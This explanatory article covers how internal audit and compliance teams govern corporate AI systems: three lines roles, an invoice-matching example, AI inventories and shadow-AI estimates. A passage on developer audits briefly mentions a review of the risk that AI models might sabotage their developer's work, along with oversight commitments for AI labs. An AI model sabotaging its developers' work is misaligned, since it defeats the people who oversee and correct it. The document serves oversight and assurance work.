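# How internal audit and compliance teams bring a company's AI systems under control and assurance

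## What internal audit and compliance do, and why AI systems are hard to fit in

Internal audit and compliance help a company stay within the limits that its board and the law set. Internal auditors examine how the company runs and report to the board on whether its safeguards work. Compliance staff interpret laws and rules for the business, help managers follow them and watch for breaches. Both functions developed around payments, contracts, ledgers and computer programs whose behaviour someone could write down in advance. Companies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, answer customers, write software and process transactions, and auditors and compliance officers must work out what would justify confidence in it.

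### Controls, and the evidence that they work

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every supplier payment above €10,000, and bars whoever requested the payment from approving it. That rule is an example of internal control, a process run by a company's people and systems that gives reasonable confidence of meeting an objective. This definition closely follows one from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The rule serves a control objective, which is a statement of what must be true for the company to manage a risk acceptably. In this case, the objective might be that the company pays only what it owes, and only to the supplier it owes. The auditor tests the rule against that objective.

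Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether they did carry it out, and whether it worked, over a period. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard under which external auditors of US listed companies examine control over financial reporting, makes this distinction, and internal auditors use it too. The approval rule has a design flaw if the manager's screen shows the supplier's name and the total but not the order or the delivery record, because she could review every payment conscientiously and still pay for goods that never came. It has an operating failure if she spent March on leave and her assistant approved payments under her password.

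The PCAOB, the US regulator of external auditors, ranks the usual tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone cannot support a conclusion that a control works. The PCAOB also accepts that internal control never guarantees its objective, so a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation. This matters a good deal for AI systems, which normally make some errors.

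An auditor's report on whether the approval rule works is assurance, meaning an independent conclusion, based on evidence, about whether governance, risk management and controls work. Under the IIA's definition, assurance also compares the subject with established criteria. An auditor who suggests putting the delivery record on the manager's screen is giving advice, which the finance director is free to refuse. Advisory work can conflict with assurance, because an auditor who took charge of redesigning the screen could not credibly give assurance on it the following year. The IIA says auditors should decline assurance work on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for.

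### Three lines, and where compliance sits

Most large companies use the IIA's Three Lines Model to describe how this work is divided. The first line owns and manages the risk; for the payment, that is the accounts department and its head. The second line advises, monitors and challenges, and includes risk management, information security and compliance. Internal audit is the third line. The numbers refer to roles rather than a sequence, and one person may hold roles in both the first and second lines. The IIA published a revised statement of the model on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), replacing a 2024 paper (IIA Netherlands, *Statements of Position*, 2026). Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure.

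Compliance deals with legal, regulatory and ethical obligations, while internal audit deals with any risk to the company's objectives. They differ more in their independence. The IIA's earlier paper described second-line roles, such as compliance, as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge feed into management's own decisions. Internal audit answers to the board, which approves its plan and hires and fires its head. A compliance officer may therefore help the accounts department write a procedure for checking suppliers against sanctions lists, and then monitor whether staff follow it. The internal auditor later tests whether the checks took place and whether compliance's monitoring would have caught a gap.

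### What counts as an AI system

Companies used automation long before they used much AI. Robotic process automation, the most common form in offices, applies fixed rules to structured data. For example, it might copy an amount into a field if the order number matches. A predictive model estimates something unknown from patterns in past data, such as the chance that a customer will default. Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using other software, with little human input. Agents are often built around a generative model, so the categories overlap.

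The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint venture of five accounting and audit associations including the IIA, publishes the most used framework for internal control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives a fuller example of an agent, one that pulls account balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks to staff, escalates exceptions and compiles the results for review.

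An auditor usually has to examine more than the model. An AI system also includes prompts, data sources, thresholds, software connections and human reviewers, and a fault in any part can produce a wrong result. Eric Wilson, head of internal audit at the energy company Gulfport, gave an example in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a 2023 IIA briefing. At a former employer, he worked on a system that combined data science, robotic process automation and AI. The company wrote controls for each part, but his team then saw that the system as a whole also needed controls, to govern how the parts interacted and how far the AI could alter the others.

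Most companies use AI that someone else developed. The developer trains the model, chooses the training data and decides when to release a new version. The company using the model writes the prompts, connects the data, sets the thresholds and appoints the reviewers. As COSO warns, it has limited information about the training data and the vendor's updates. It is still accountable for the system's results, even though it cannot inspect the model. Some companies are both developer and user, such as a bank that trains a credit model on its own loan records.

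### Four strains, seen in an invoice system

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer receives 5,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI system reads each one, extracts the supplier, amount and order number, and looks for the matching purchase order. It gives the match a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 95, the system posts the invoice to the accounts as a debt due for payment. All other invoices go to a clerk. This task is common, and COSO lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders among its examples of what generative AI does in business.

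A program with fixed rules could do part of this job, and auditors know how to audit one. They test each rule, check that nobody can alter the program without authorisation, and then rely on the result. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the company's general controls over its technology work. In later years the auditor may be able to test less, depending partly on whether the control has changed since the last audit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the IIA's first paper on the subject, took a similar view of machines. It listed fewer errors, through "perfectly repeatable machine actions", among the benefits of AI.

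The invoice system does not fit that picture, first because its outputs vary. A generative model may give two different order numbers for the same scan if it is submitted twice. Some settings reduce this variation, and a predictive model that nobody retrains will normally give the same answer to the same input. Even then, nobody can tell from its rules how it will treat an invoice in a layout that is new to it. A wrong answer can also look exactly like a right one. The score alone does not solve this, because it is also an output of the system, and someone has to check whether matches scored 96 are right about 96 times in 100. COSO therefore advises companies to treat outputs as claims that need validation.

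The system also changes often. The vendor updates the model, an analyst rewords the prompt to deal with a troublesome supplier, or the accounts manager lowers the threshold to 90 at year-end because the clerks have a backlog. The people making these changes may not see them as software changes. Performance can shift even if nobody in the company changes anything, because suppliers redesign their invoices. Such change over time, whether it comes from the data, the usage or the model itself, is usually called drift. An auditor's test in March gives good evidence about the system at that time, but may not show how it performs later.

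Errors also spread as fast as the system works. If two invoices in a hundred go wrong, the manufacturer has 100 bad ones a month, and they may cluster. A clerk who misreads a new tax line may ask a colleague after the third puzzling invoice, but a system can repeat the mistake on every invoice with that line and give each a high score, so none of them reaches the clerk.

The last difficulty is finding the AI systems to audit. Installing an accounting program used to take a budget and a project team, which auditors could notice, but a clerk can start pasting invoices into a public chatbot without either. Using AI without the company's approval or knowledge is known as shadow AI, and an auditor cannot choose a system for audit if nobody has recorded that it exists.

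Auditors have always tested the work of people, who also vary, change and make mistakes, and this is why the professional bodies have kept their methods. COSO holds that its 2013 framework still applies. But the invoice system falls between the two cases that auditors know. When a person operates a control, the PCAOB has the auditor consider whether that person has the authority and competence to do it, and the auditor can ask her why she approved a particular payment. When a fixed program operates the control, a small test provides a lot of evidence, because the program treats like cases alike. The AI system handles the volume of a program but has some of the variability of a person. The auditor can ask it for its reasons, but the explanation it generates is another output that has to be validated.

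### Guidance without a requirement

Internal auditors have had guidance on AI since the IIA's 2017 paper, the first of three that set out an AI auditing framework. The framework had six components, all within the company's AI strategy: governance, data architecture and infrastructure, data quality, performance measurement, the human factor, and the "black box", meaning the parts of a system whose workings its users cannot see. The IIA completed the series in 2018 with objectives and procedures that it offered as examples rather than a prescribed audit plan.

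Some of those procedures now look weak. For the black box problem, the auditor was to review the company's policies on developing AI and interview the people responsible for its outcomes to verify that they could explain the underlying algorithms. On the PCAOB's scale, that is inspection of documents plus inquiry, without any reperformance. An accounts manager might explain invoice matching very well even while the system was posting invoices to the wrong orders.

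In its 2023 briefing, the IIA nevertheless judged the framework "largely relevant and useful", and Wilson called it ahead of its time. He also said in the briefing that some components of AI systems are so different from anything auditors had examined before that users and auditors may not understand what the system is doing. The two judgements are compatible if the framework is a list of subjects to cover, but harder to reconcile if it is supposed to tell an auditor how to test those subjects.

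IIA Netherlands announced an update to the framework that January in *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024), and the IIA's own page for the *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) is dated 13 September. The new version has more on generative AI and includes a checklist for auditors who are starting out. By August 2026 the IIA had added questionnaires for managers, risk teams, audit committees and boards, and a collection of prompts for auditors' own use, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance that adapts its 2013 framework to generative AI, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026).

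None of this binds an internal auditor. The IIA's binding instrument is the Topical Requirement, which sets a minimum baseline for auditing a particular risk. According to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?*, auditors must apply one whenever they give assurance on its topic, and must document their reasons for leaving any part out. When they give advice, applying it is only recommended. Each requirement takes effect twelve months after issue, and outside reviewers of an audit function then check for conformance. The cybersecurity requirement took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the list in UHY (2026), and others cover third parties and organisational behaviour. The newest, the *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026), takes effect on 30 April 2027.

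By mid-2026 the IIA had issued no such requirement for AI. The schedule that its vice president for standards showed in March listed none in preparation (Seeuws, 2026, *IPPF Update*). The topics due for public consultation were bribery and corruption, talent management and fraud risk. Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025), in *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard*, explained that the IIA picks mature areas with well-established practices, and that there was not yet agreement on how companies should govern and control AI. They thought guidance and education were more appropriate for now.

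Assurance needs criteria, and without a common baseline each audit function selects its own, so two competent teams could examine the same invoice system and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. Some criteria are still mandatory. The IIA's general standards apply to every engagement, and its requirements on third parties or cybersecurity can also apply if the risk assessment points to the vendor or to a cyberattack. But the auditor has to choose a criterion for judging whether 95 is a defensible threshold for posting an invoice, and be ready to justify that choice.

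## Who answers for an AI system: business managers, technical teams, risk, compliance and audit

Before an auditor can judge whether 95 is a defensible threshold for posting invoices, she needs to know who chose it. Possibly nobody did, because the vendor shipped the product with 95 as the default, an engineer left it there, and the accounts department assumed it was a technical setting. The Three Lines Model is of limited help because it assigns roles in general terms. Under the IIA's 2024 version, the board determines how much risk the company will accept, but somebody still has to work out what that means for a prompt or a threshold.

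### What each group decides, does, checks and reports

The risk owner is the named manager who answers for an AI system's results and risks and has authority to change or stop it. For the invoice system, this is the accounts manager. She decides what the system may do and how many wrong postings to tolerate, within limits that the finance director sets, and she reports the results to him. COSO also calls for named owners. One owner per system is safer than two. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, advises AI developers not to split ultimate responsibility between executives, mainly because splitting responsibility can dilute it.

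The technical team is the engineers or data scientists who build, configure or maintain the system, whether they work for the company or the vendor. They write the prompt, connect the data, run tests and log every change. They must also give the accounts manager figures she can use, such as how many wrong invoices each possible threshold would let through. The IIA counts back-office support as first-line work, so in-house engineers also manage risks of their own. For example, they are responsible for repairing a broken data feed and do not need to wait for anyone's decision.

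The risk function proposes a limit on wrong postings, but the finance director decides whether to adopt it. The risk function also calculates the error rate from its own sample instead of accepting the engineers' figure, and challenges the accounts manager if that rate is getting worse. It reports to senior executives on whether the controls are adequate.

Compliance does similar work on legal questions, such as which tax details the company must record. Schuett puts legal and compliance staff in the model's second line if they only support the business, and in the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. If the manufacturer's compliance officer must clear each new supplier before the system can match that supplier's invoices, she is operating a control, and someone else has to check it.

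Internal auditors test whether everyone else's work on the system is effective, and they make no decisions about the system themselves. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett writes that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that account.

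### The invoice system, part by part

The manufacturer might divide the duties like this:

| Part of the system | Risk owner (accounts manager) | Technical team | Risk function | Compliance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Approves changes that could affect matching or posting | Writes it, keeps old versions, tests new wording on past invoices | Defines which changes need approval; challenges the test results | Checks that new wording keeps the required tax details | Traces a sample of changes to a test and an approval |
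| Data sources | Decides which supplier and order records the system may use | Connects them, restricts access, repairs failed feeds | Monitors errors by source | Sets out the legal limits on personal data and storage | Tests whether the records are complete and current |
| Posting threshold | Sets it within the finance director's limit and records why | Calculates the errors expected at each level; applies the chosen one | Proposes the limit; measures actual errors | Identifies invoices that a person must check by law | Repeats the error calculation; looks for unapproved changes |
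| Model version | Accepts an update, or postpones it if the vendor allows | Records the version; repeats the tests after each update | Reviews the results and escalates if they are worse | Checks changes in the vendor's terms | Tests whether every update led to new tests |
| Switching off | Decides, without needing anyone's permission | Carries it out; may pause the system in an emergency | Proposes triggers; goes to the finance director if the owner does not act | Advises on any duty to notify authorities | Checks that staff have rehearsed it; reports inaction to the board |

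The accounts manager may have little control over the model version. If the vendor updates the model without offering a choice, she can only ask for new tests and, if they go badly, stop using it. Clerks who have handled only the difficult invoices for a year would then suddenly face all 5,000, so she has little real power to stop using the model unless she has people to do the work by hand. Engineers also need permission to pause the system at two in the morning, but she should decide whether to restart it.

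### How the allocation goes wrong

An accounts manager can be the named risk owner of an AI system and still be unable to judge it. Suppose her monthly report gives a single figure, 98% accuracy. She may not know whether it covers all invoices or only those that the system posted, or whether a €90,000 error counts the same as a €9 one. An auditor can find out quite quickly whether she is able to judge the system by asking what result would make her switch it off. She needs figures in her own terms, such as wrong postings and the money involved, and someone outside the technical team to check them, but she does not need to learn how the model works.

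If the owner cannot judge, the engineers will end up deciding, often without meaning to. Suppose that 800 of the month's 5,000 invoices score between 90 and 95, and that the scores are accurate, so 5 to 10 in every 100 matches in this range are wrong. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 would spare the clerks 800 reviews a month, or 40 hours at three minutes each, but it would let through 40 to 80 wrong matches that a clerk could have caught. An engineer can do this calculation but has no authority to decide whether the trade is worth making, because the accounts department and its suppliers bear the consequences. If the threshold of 95 is in a configuration file and nobody has approved it, an engineer has set the company's risk tolerance by default.

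Some companies give responsibility for their AI systems to an AI committee with members from legal, security, finance and IT. Such a committee might approve the invoice system in January. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout in March and wrong postings double, the committee may not meet until April, and no single member can stop the system or has to explain the losses. Davies and Zhivitskaya, in a 2018 study that Schuett quotes, observed that when several people are in charge "no one really is". A committee can still do useful work by refusing projects or attaching conditions to them, as long as it names the manager who will answer for each system it approves.

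A shortage of expertise can also lead the second line to build the systems it should challenge. If the risk function employs the only two people in the company who understand language models, the accounts department will ask them to write the prompt and choose the test invoices. A few months later, the same people review the prompt and the tests. This breaks no rule of the three lines model, but it leaves nobody in management to challenge the work. Banks try to avoid this by separating model validation from development. A smaller company could borrow a reviewer from another department, and its internal auditors should rely less on the risk function's tests.

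Besides staying out of the building work, the risk function needs adequate information. Zhivitskaya's earlier research, which Schuett also cites, found that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Giving the risk function direct access to the invoice system's logs would be a cheap remedy.

### Personal accountability in UK finance

The manufacturer can choose how formally it names an owner. Banks and most other financial firms in the UK have less choice, because the Senior Managers Regime makes their top managers personally accountable. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can take action against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

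The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of these firms, spent much of 2026 explaining how its existing rules apply to AI. In July it published a review of AI in retail finance, after members of parliament had criticised the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). In October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its AI testing schemes. The law firm Latham & Watkins said in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that the examples should help firms apply the existing framework.

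In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations about AI agents for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A bank therefore cannot pass its accountability to an agent or to the engineers who configured it.

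David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples give little indication of what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. The regime settles who answers, but it is harder to say which steps are reasonable for a manager whose system gives variable outputs and changes when a vendor updates it. Until the FCA or a tribunal is more specific, the manager's best protection is probably the kind of file the invoice table would produce, with approved thresholds, test results and a record of who challenged them.

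The FCA has also proposed to let firms notify it of some senior appointments instead of seeking its approval first. Lawyers warned that this could let unsuitable people into senior roles, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. For those appointments, the firm would have to judge for itself whether a candidate is fit to answer for its AI systems.

### Advising before launch and auditing afterwards

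An auditor who first looks at the invoice system after a year may find that nobody logged the changes to the prompt and nobody can reconstruct them. Davies and Zhivitskaya found that people in other industries often see internal audit as intervening too late. Schuett cites them alongside research in which internal auditors worked with management instead of monitoring it. Auditors who advise early avoid intervening too late, but they also become closer to the managers whose work they will judge.

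The IIA's definition of advisory services includes helping to design and implement new systems, as long as the auditors take on no management responsibility. Before launch, an auditor can point out, for example, that the design has no log of prompt changes. She should not choose thresholds, write controls or approve the launch. Even an informal sign-off is risky, because managers may later cite it as their reason for going ahead.

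Standard 2.2 of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. Advice alone does not make her responsible, so an audit function can advise on the invoice system in April and audit it the following February. The head of audit must first confirm that the advice did not compromise anyone's objectivity, and staff the audit accordingly. The simplest way is to send a different auditor, with a record of what audit recommended and what the accounts manager decided.

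If the auditor had instead managed the launch on secondment until June 2026, the presumption would last until June 2027. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same danger at AI developers that recruit auditors from their own technical or safety teams. These auditors could end up auditing controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. If the head of audit takes charge of the company's AI compliance programme, for example, the whole audit function loses its independence on that subject, and the IIA then expects a qualified third party to provide the assurance.

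### Does dividing the work reduce risk?

In a 2022 article, Schuett argues for applying the three lines to companies that develop and deploy the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. He would put managers of AI products and leaders of research projects in the first line. Existing risk, legal and compliance teams would form most of the second, because a separate AI risk team could spread responsibility too thinly. Internal audit would be the third.

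He expects three main benefits. A clear allocation of responsibility should close some of the gaps that can open when two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. Auditors should find practices that look good on paper but fail in use. The board would get information that does not come from the executives it oversees.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and 88% of audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said so in 2021. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The research he did find covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. One survey of 37 audit heads at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units.

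Critics say that the three lines model creates a false sense of security, costs too much and relies on second-line staff who lack the skills to challenge the first line. Schuett accepts that these shortcomings are real but does not think they discredit the model. He also doubts that adding a fourth or fifth line, as some propose, would improve it. He thinks companies should ask how to implement the model well, because its effect depends mostly on how they implement it.

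This reply is only partly convincing. If poor implementation can explain every failure, then no failure counts against the model, and its successes may equally be due to good staff. Schuett answers the charge of false security better when he proposes that internal auditors assess how the company has implemented the three lines, as well as the risks themselves. For the invoice system, an auditor could check who approved each of the last five threshold changes. If an engineer approved all five, the company is not following its responsibility table.

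Schuett says more about unclear roles and duplicated work in his later article. When compliance, internal audit and outside auditors all report to the board without coordinating, directors can get "assurance fatigue" while some risks still go unexamined. Unclear roles make coordination harder. Schuett recommends that the head of internal audit coordinate the work, as the IIA's Standard 9.5 already requires. Under the standard, the head of audit must also consider relying on work others have done. If the manufacturer's risk function already rechecks 200 matches a month, the auditor might repeat twenty of those checks instead of drawing another 200 matches. Schuett would accept unnecessary duplication rather than leave a gap where the risks are catastrophic, but an invoice system hardly justifies that.

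### Internal audit at AI developers

AI developers have a particular reason to want independent checks, because the people who build a model often evaluate it too. They have strong incentives to release it, so they may play down worrying results. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, challenge biased readings of the results and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. In the October 2024 version of his article, he wrote that no company building the most advanced models seemed to have an internal audit function.

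He concedes that auditors would slow things down, that senior management might capture them, and that few candidates know both AI and auditing. He replies to the concern about delay that rushing can be expensive: Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not a close fit, because an audit of risk management would not necessarily have caught an error in a demo. He recommends outside auditors as an additional safeguard against capture, but does not think they could replace an internal function, because they lack context, may not get sensitive information and usually see the company at only one point in time.

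Gomez and colleagues, who work with the London non-profit Arcadia Impact, distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance, including who may approve a release. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. In 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

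Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between developers' major model releases, so a yearly audit of the model would miss two releases out of three. They would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems and review the fastest-changing areas more often, particularly after an incident. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They base the design on professional standards and practice in other industries, and report no trial of it at a developer.

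Access to secrets may be the hardest part. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. Gomez and colleagues present this as a workable way to protect secrets, but it is close to inquiry, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest kind of audit evidence.

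The EU already expects some assurance of this sort. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers of general models. Under Commitment 8, signatories must define and document who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and those people report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues read the code as letting each company decide whether its own staff or an outside firm does the assessment.

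### The promises to the White House

In the United States, six companies made a similar commitment on 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls over its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from these three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

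The signatories set dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

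The accord resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but it is unclear which line the internal team belongs to. In Mascellino's account, the team checks controls and reports to the board committee, as internal auditors would. The December commitments describe a team that will "monitor model safety", which is closer to second-line work, and such a team cannot give independent assurance about its own monitoring.

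The external auditor's task is also vague. According to Mascellino, the auditor will assess whether the controls work, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditor will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These tests differ because a model could do what its designers intended while the controls against its misuse failed. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for them to test against, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

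## Listing the company's AI systems and choosing which to audit

A manager can answer for an AI system only if the company knows the system exists. An AI inventory records the AI systems a company uses, along with each system's owner, purpose and risk level. Auditors choose what to audit from the inventory, so they also have to test whether it is complete.

### What counts as one entry

Suppose the manufacturer licenses one language model and uses it to match invoices, rank job applicants and draft replies to customers. Its inventory would have one entry if it listed models, but three if it listed uses. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, left the choice open in its November 2025 draft AI guidelines for financial firms, which asked for an inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes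 consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported. The draft had placed the inventory under oversight and risk management systems, and the final requirements in that area apply from October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

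A list of AI uses suits an auditor better than a list of models. A list of models would be shorter, but a model that handles both invoices and job applicants would appear on one line, although a different manager is responsible for each use and errors affect different people. COSO tells companies to list their use cases, and US federal agencies list theirs. The US environmental regulator, the EPA (2026), defines a use case as any specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues note in *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, a guide from the IIA's Spanish institute, that the EU's risk classes also depend on what a system is for.

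A workable entry in the list covers one AI system with one purpose and one owner. Matching invoices and ranking applicants need different prompts, data and reviewers, so they count as separate systems even though they use the same model. Each entry records which model the system uses, so when the vendor updates a model, the company can find every system that depends on it.

Counting every use becomes unmanageable with general tools. For example, 900 office staff with a chat assistant may have hundreds of uses for it. US agencies had the same problem. Their 2025 inventory passed 3,600 use cases, up from about 2,133 a year earlier, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created a separate category for widely used commercial tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) accordingly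 has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones. The manufacturer could list its chat assistant once, for drafting and summarising, and require a separate entry once someone uses it to help make a decision about a person, a payment or a product.

Some of the federal rules on status are worth copying. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) counts a use as operational if the agency is "actively" authorising or using it, so a tool that staff use without permission still belongs on the list. When in doubt, agencies should include a use unless a specified exclusion applies. They must report a retired use for one more year and may never reuse its identifier. A company's auditor can use retired entries to check whether engineers withdrew the system's access.

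### The entry for the invoice system

COSO suggests recording each AI use's type, owner, objective, data sources, model, hosting, importance, version, change log and links to other systems. Its sample entry is for a system that extracts fields from suppliers' PDF invoices. The entry gives the owner as "AP Ops", the accounts payable team, although COSO asks for a named owner. Unlike the sample system, the manufacturer's system also posts invoices to the accounts, so its entry needs to state what the system may do without a person.

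| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | AI-014, in use |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and post confident matches |
| Outside its purpose | Approving payments; adding suppliers or changing their details |
| Risk owner | The accounts manager, by name |
| Technical team | Finance systems engineers; the vendor for the model |
| Model and hosting | Vendor's language model, with version and date of last update; vendor's cloud |
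| Prompt | Current version, with a link to the change log |
| Data sources | Scanned invoices, purchase orders, supplier register |
| What it may do alone | Post an invoice with a confidence score above 95 |
| Human review | Clerks check all other invoices |
| Volume | 5,000 invoices a month |
| Connected systems | Accounting system (can write to it); payment run (relies on the postings) |
| Risk level | High, with the reasons |
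| Last test and last audit | Dates and results |
| Last confirmed | Date, and who confirmed it |

An agent needs further fields, mainly for its permissions. Banks may also have to mark which entries meet their supervisors' definition of a model.

The accounts manager should confirm the entry every quarter or so, because the prompt and the model version will change. An auditor should do more than ask her whether the entry is accurate. The auditor can open the configuration file to check whether the threshold is 95, then look up the system's account in the accounting software to see what it has permission to write.

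### Finding AI that nobody listed

Few companies regularly look for unlisted AI. In a study sponsored by IBM (2025) of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. Of those with a policy, 34% regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, or about one in eight of the whole sample. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys, but every method misses some kind of AI.

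Purchasing and expense records are the easiest place to start. An auditor searches the ledger for the names of AI vendors and the card statements for small monthly subscriptions. She will not find free tools this way, or AI features that a vendor has added to software the company already buys, so she can miss much of the company's AI use. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2025), only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work.

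Login records cover free tools only if staff open them through the company's central login, and most staff do not. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as summarised by DomainTools, looked at employees who routinely used generative AI on company devices. It found that 72% had registered with a private email address and 17% had used a work address without the company's login system. This leaves about 11% whose use would appear in the login records.

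Network logs are better, since they record connections from company devices to AI services whichever account the employee uses. They do not cover personal phones, and they do not reveal an AI feature inside approved software, because its traffic goes to an address the company already trusts. They also do not show what employees used a service for, so 200 visits to a chatbot might be for one purpose or fifty.

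Software that calls a model over the internet normally needs an access key, a secret code issued by the provider. A list of active keys, with the bill for each, shows fairly well what the company's own engineers have built. It can miss some systems, however, because engineers sometimes share one key among several or pay for one with a personal card. Many companies also control their keys poorly. Only 46% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study secured the keys and machine accounts in their AI workflows, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

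An auditor can also have engineers search the company's stored code for AI libraries and the web addresses of model providers. This search finds systems that share a key, but it also finds abandoned experiments, which someone has to remove from the results. It misses spreadsheet macros, tools that staff build without writing code, and anything stored only on a laptop.

Companies learn about AI in the software they buy mainly by sending questionnaires to vendors. The answers are only claims by vendors, who have a commercial interest, and the next software release can make them wrong.

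Staff surveys reveal AI use on personal phones and free accounts, and they are the only method here that collects information directly on what people use AI for. But people hold back if an honest answer could get them into trouble. It helps to ask which tasks they use AI for before asking about tools, and to promise that nobody will be disciplined for what they disclose by a certain date.

### Estimating how much is missing

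An auditor with two lists from different sources can estimate how many systems are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Say the network logs yield 120 AI systems and the staff survey yields 80, with 48 on both lists. So 48 of the survey's 80 systems, or 60%, are also in the logs. If the survey picked up a fair cross-section of everything the company uses, then the logs contain about 60% of everything. They contain 120 systems, and 120 is 60% of 200. In one step:

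estimated total = (systems in logs × systems in survey) ÷ systems on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200

Counting the shared systems once, the company has found 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different systems, or about 76% of the estimated 200. About 48 more are still unlisted (the match with the number on both lists is a coincidence). The estimate is rough from chance alone. The usual statistical formula gives a 95% range of about 172 to 226 systems, so the company may have found between 67% and 88% of them.

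The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system in the logs is as likely as any other to appear in the survey. Suppose the company has another 100 systems, all used on personal phones, that employees would rather not mention. Neither list includes them. The counts are still 120, 80 and 48, and the estimate is still 200, but the company has 300 systems and has found about half of them.

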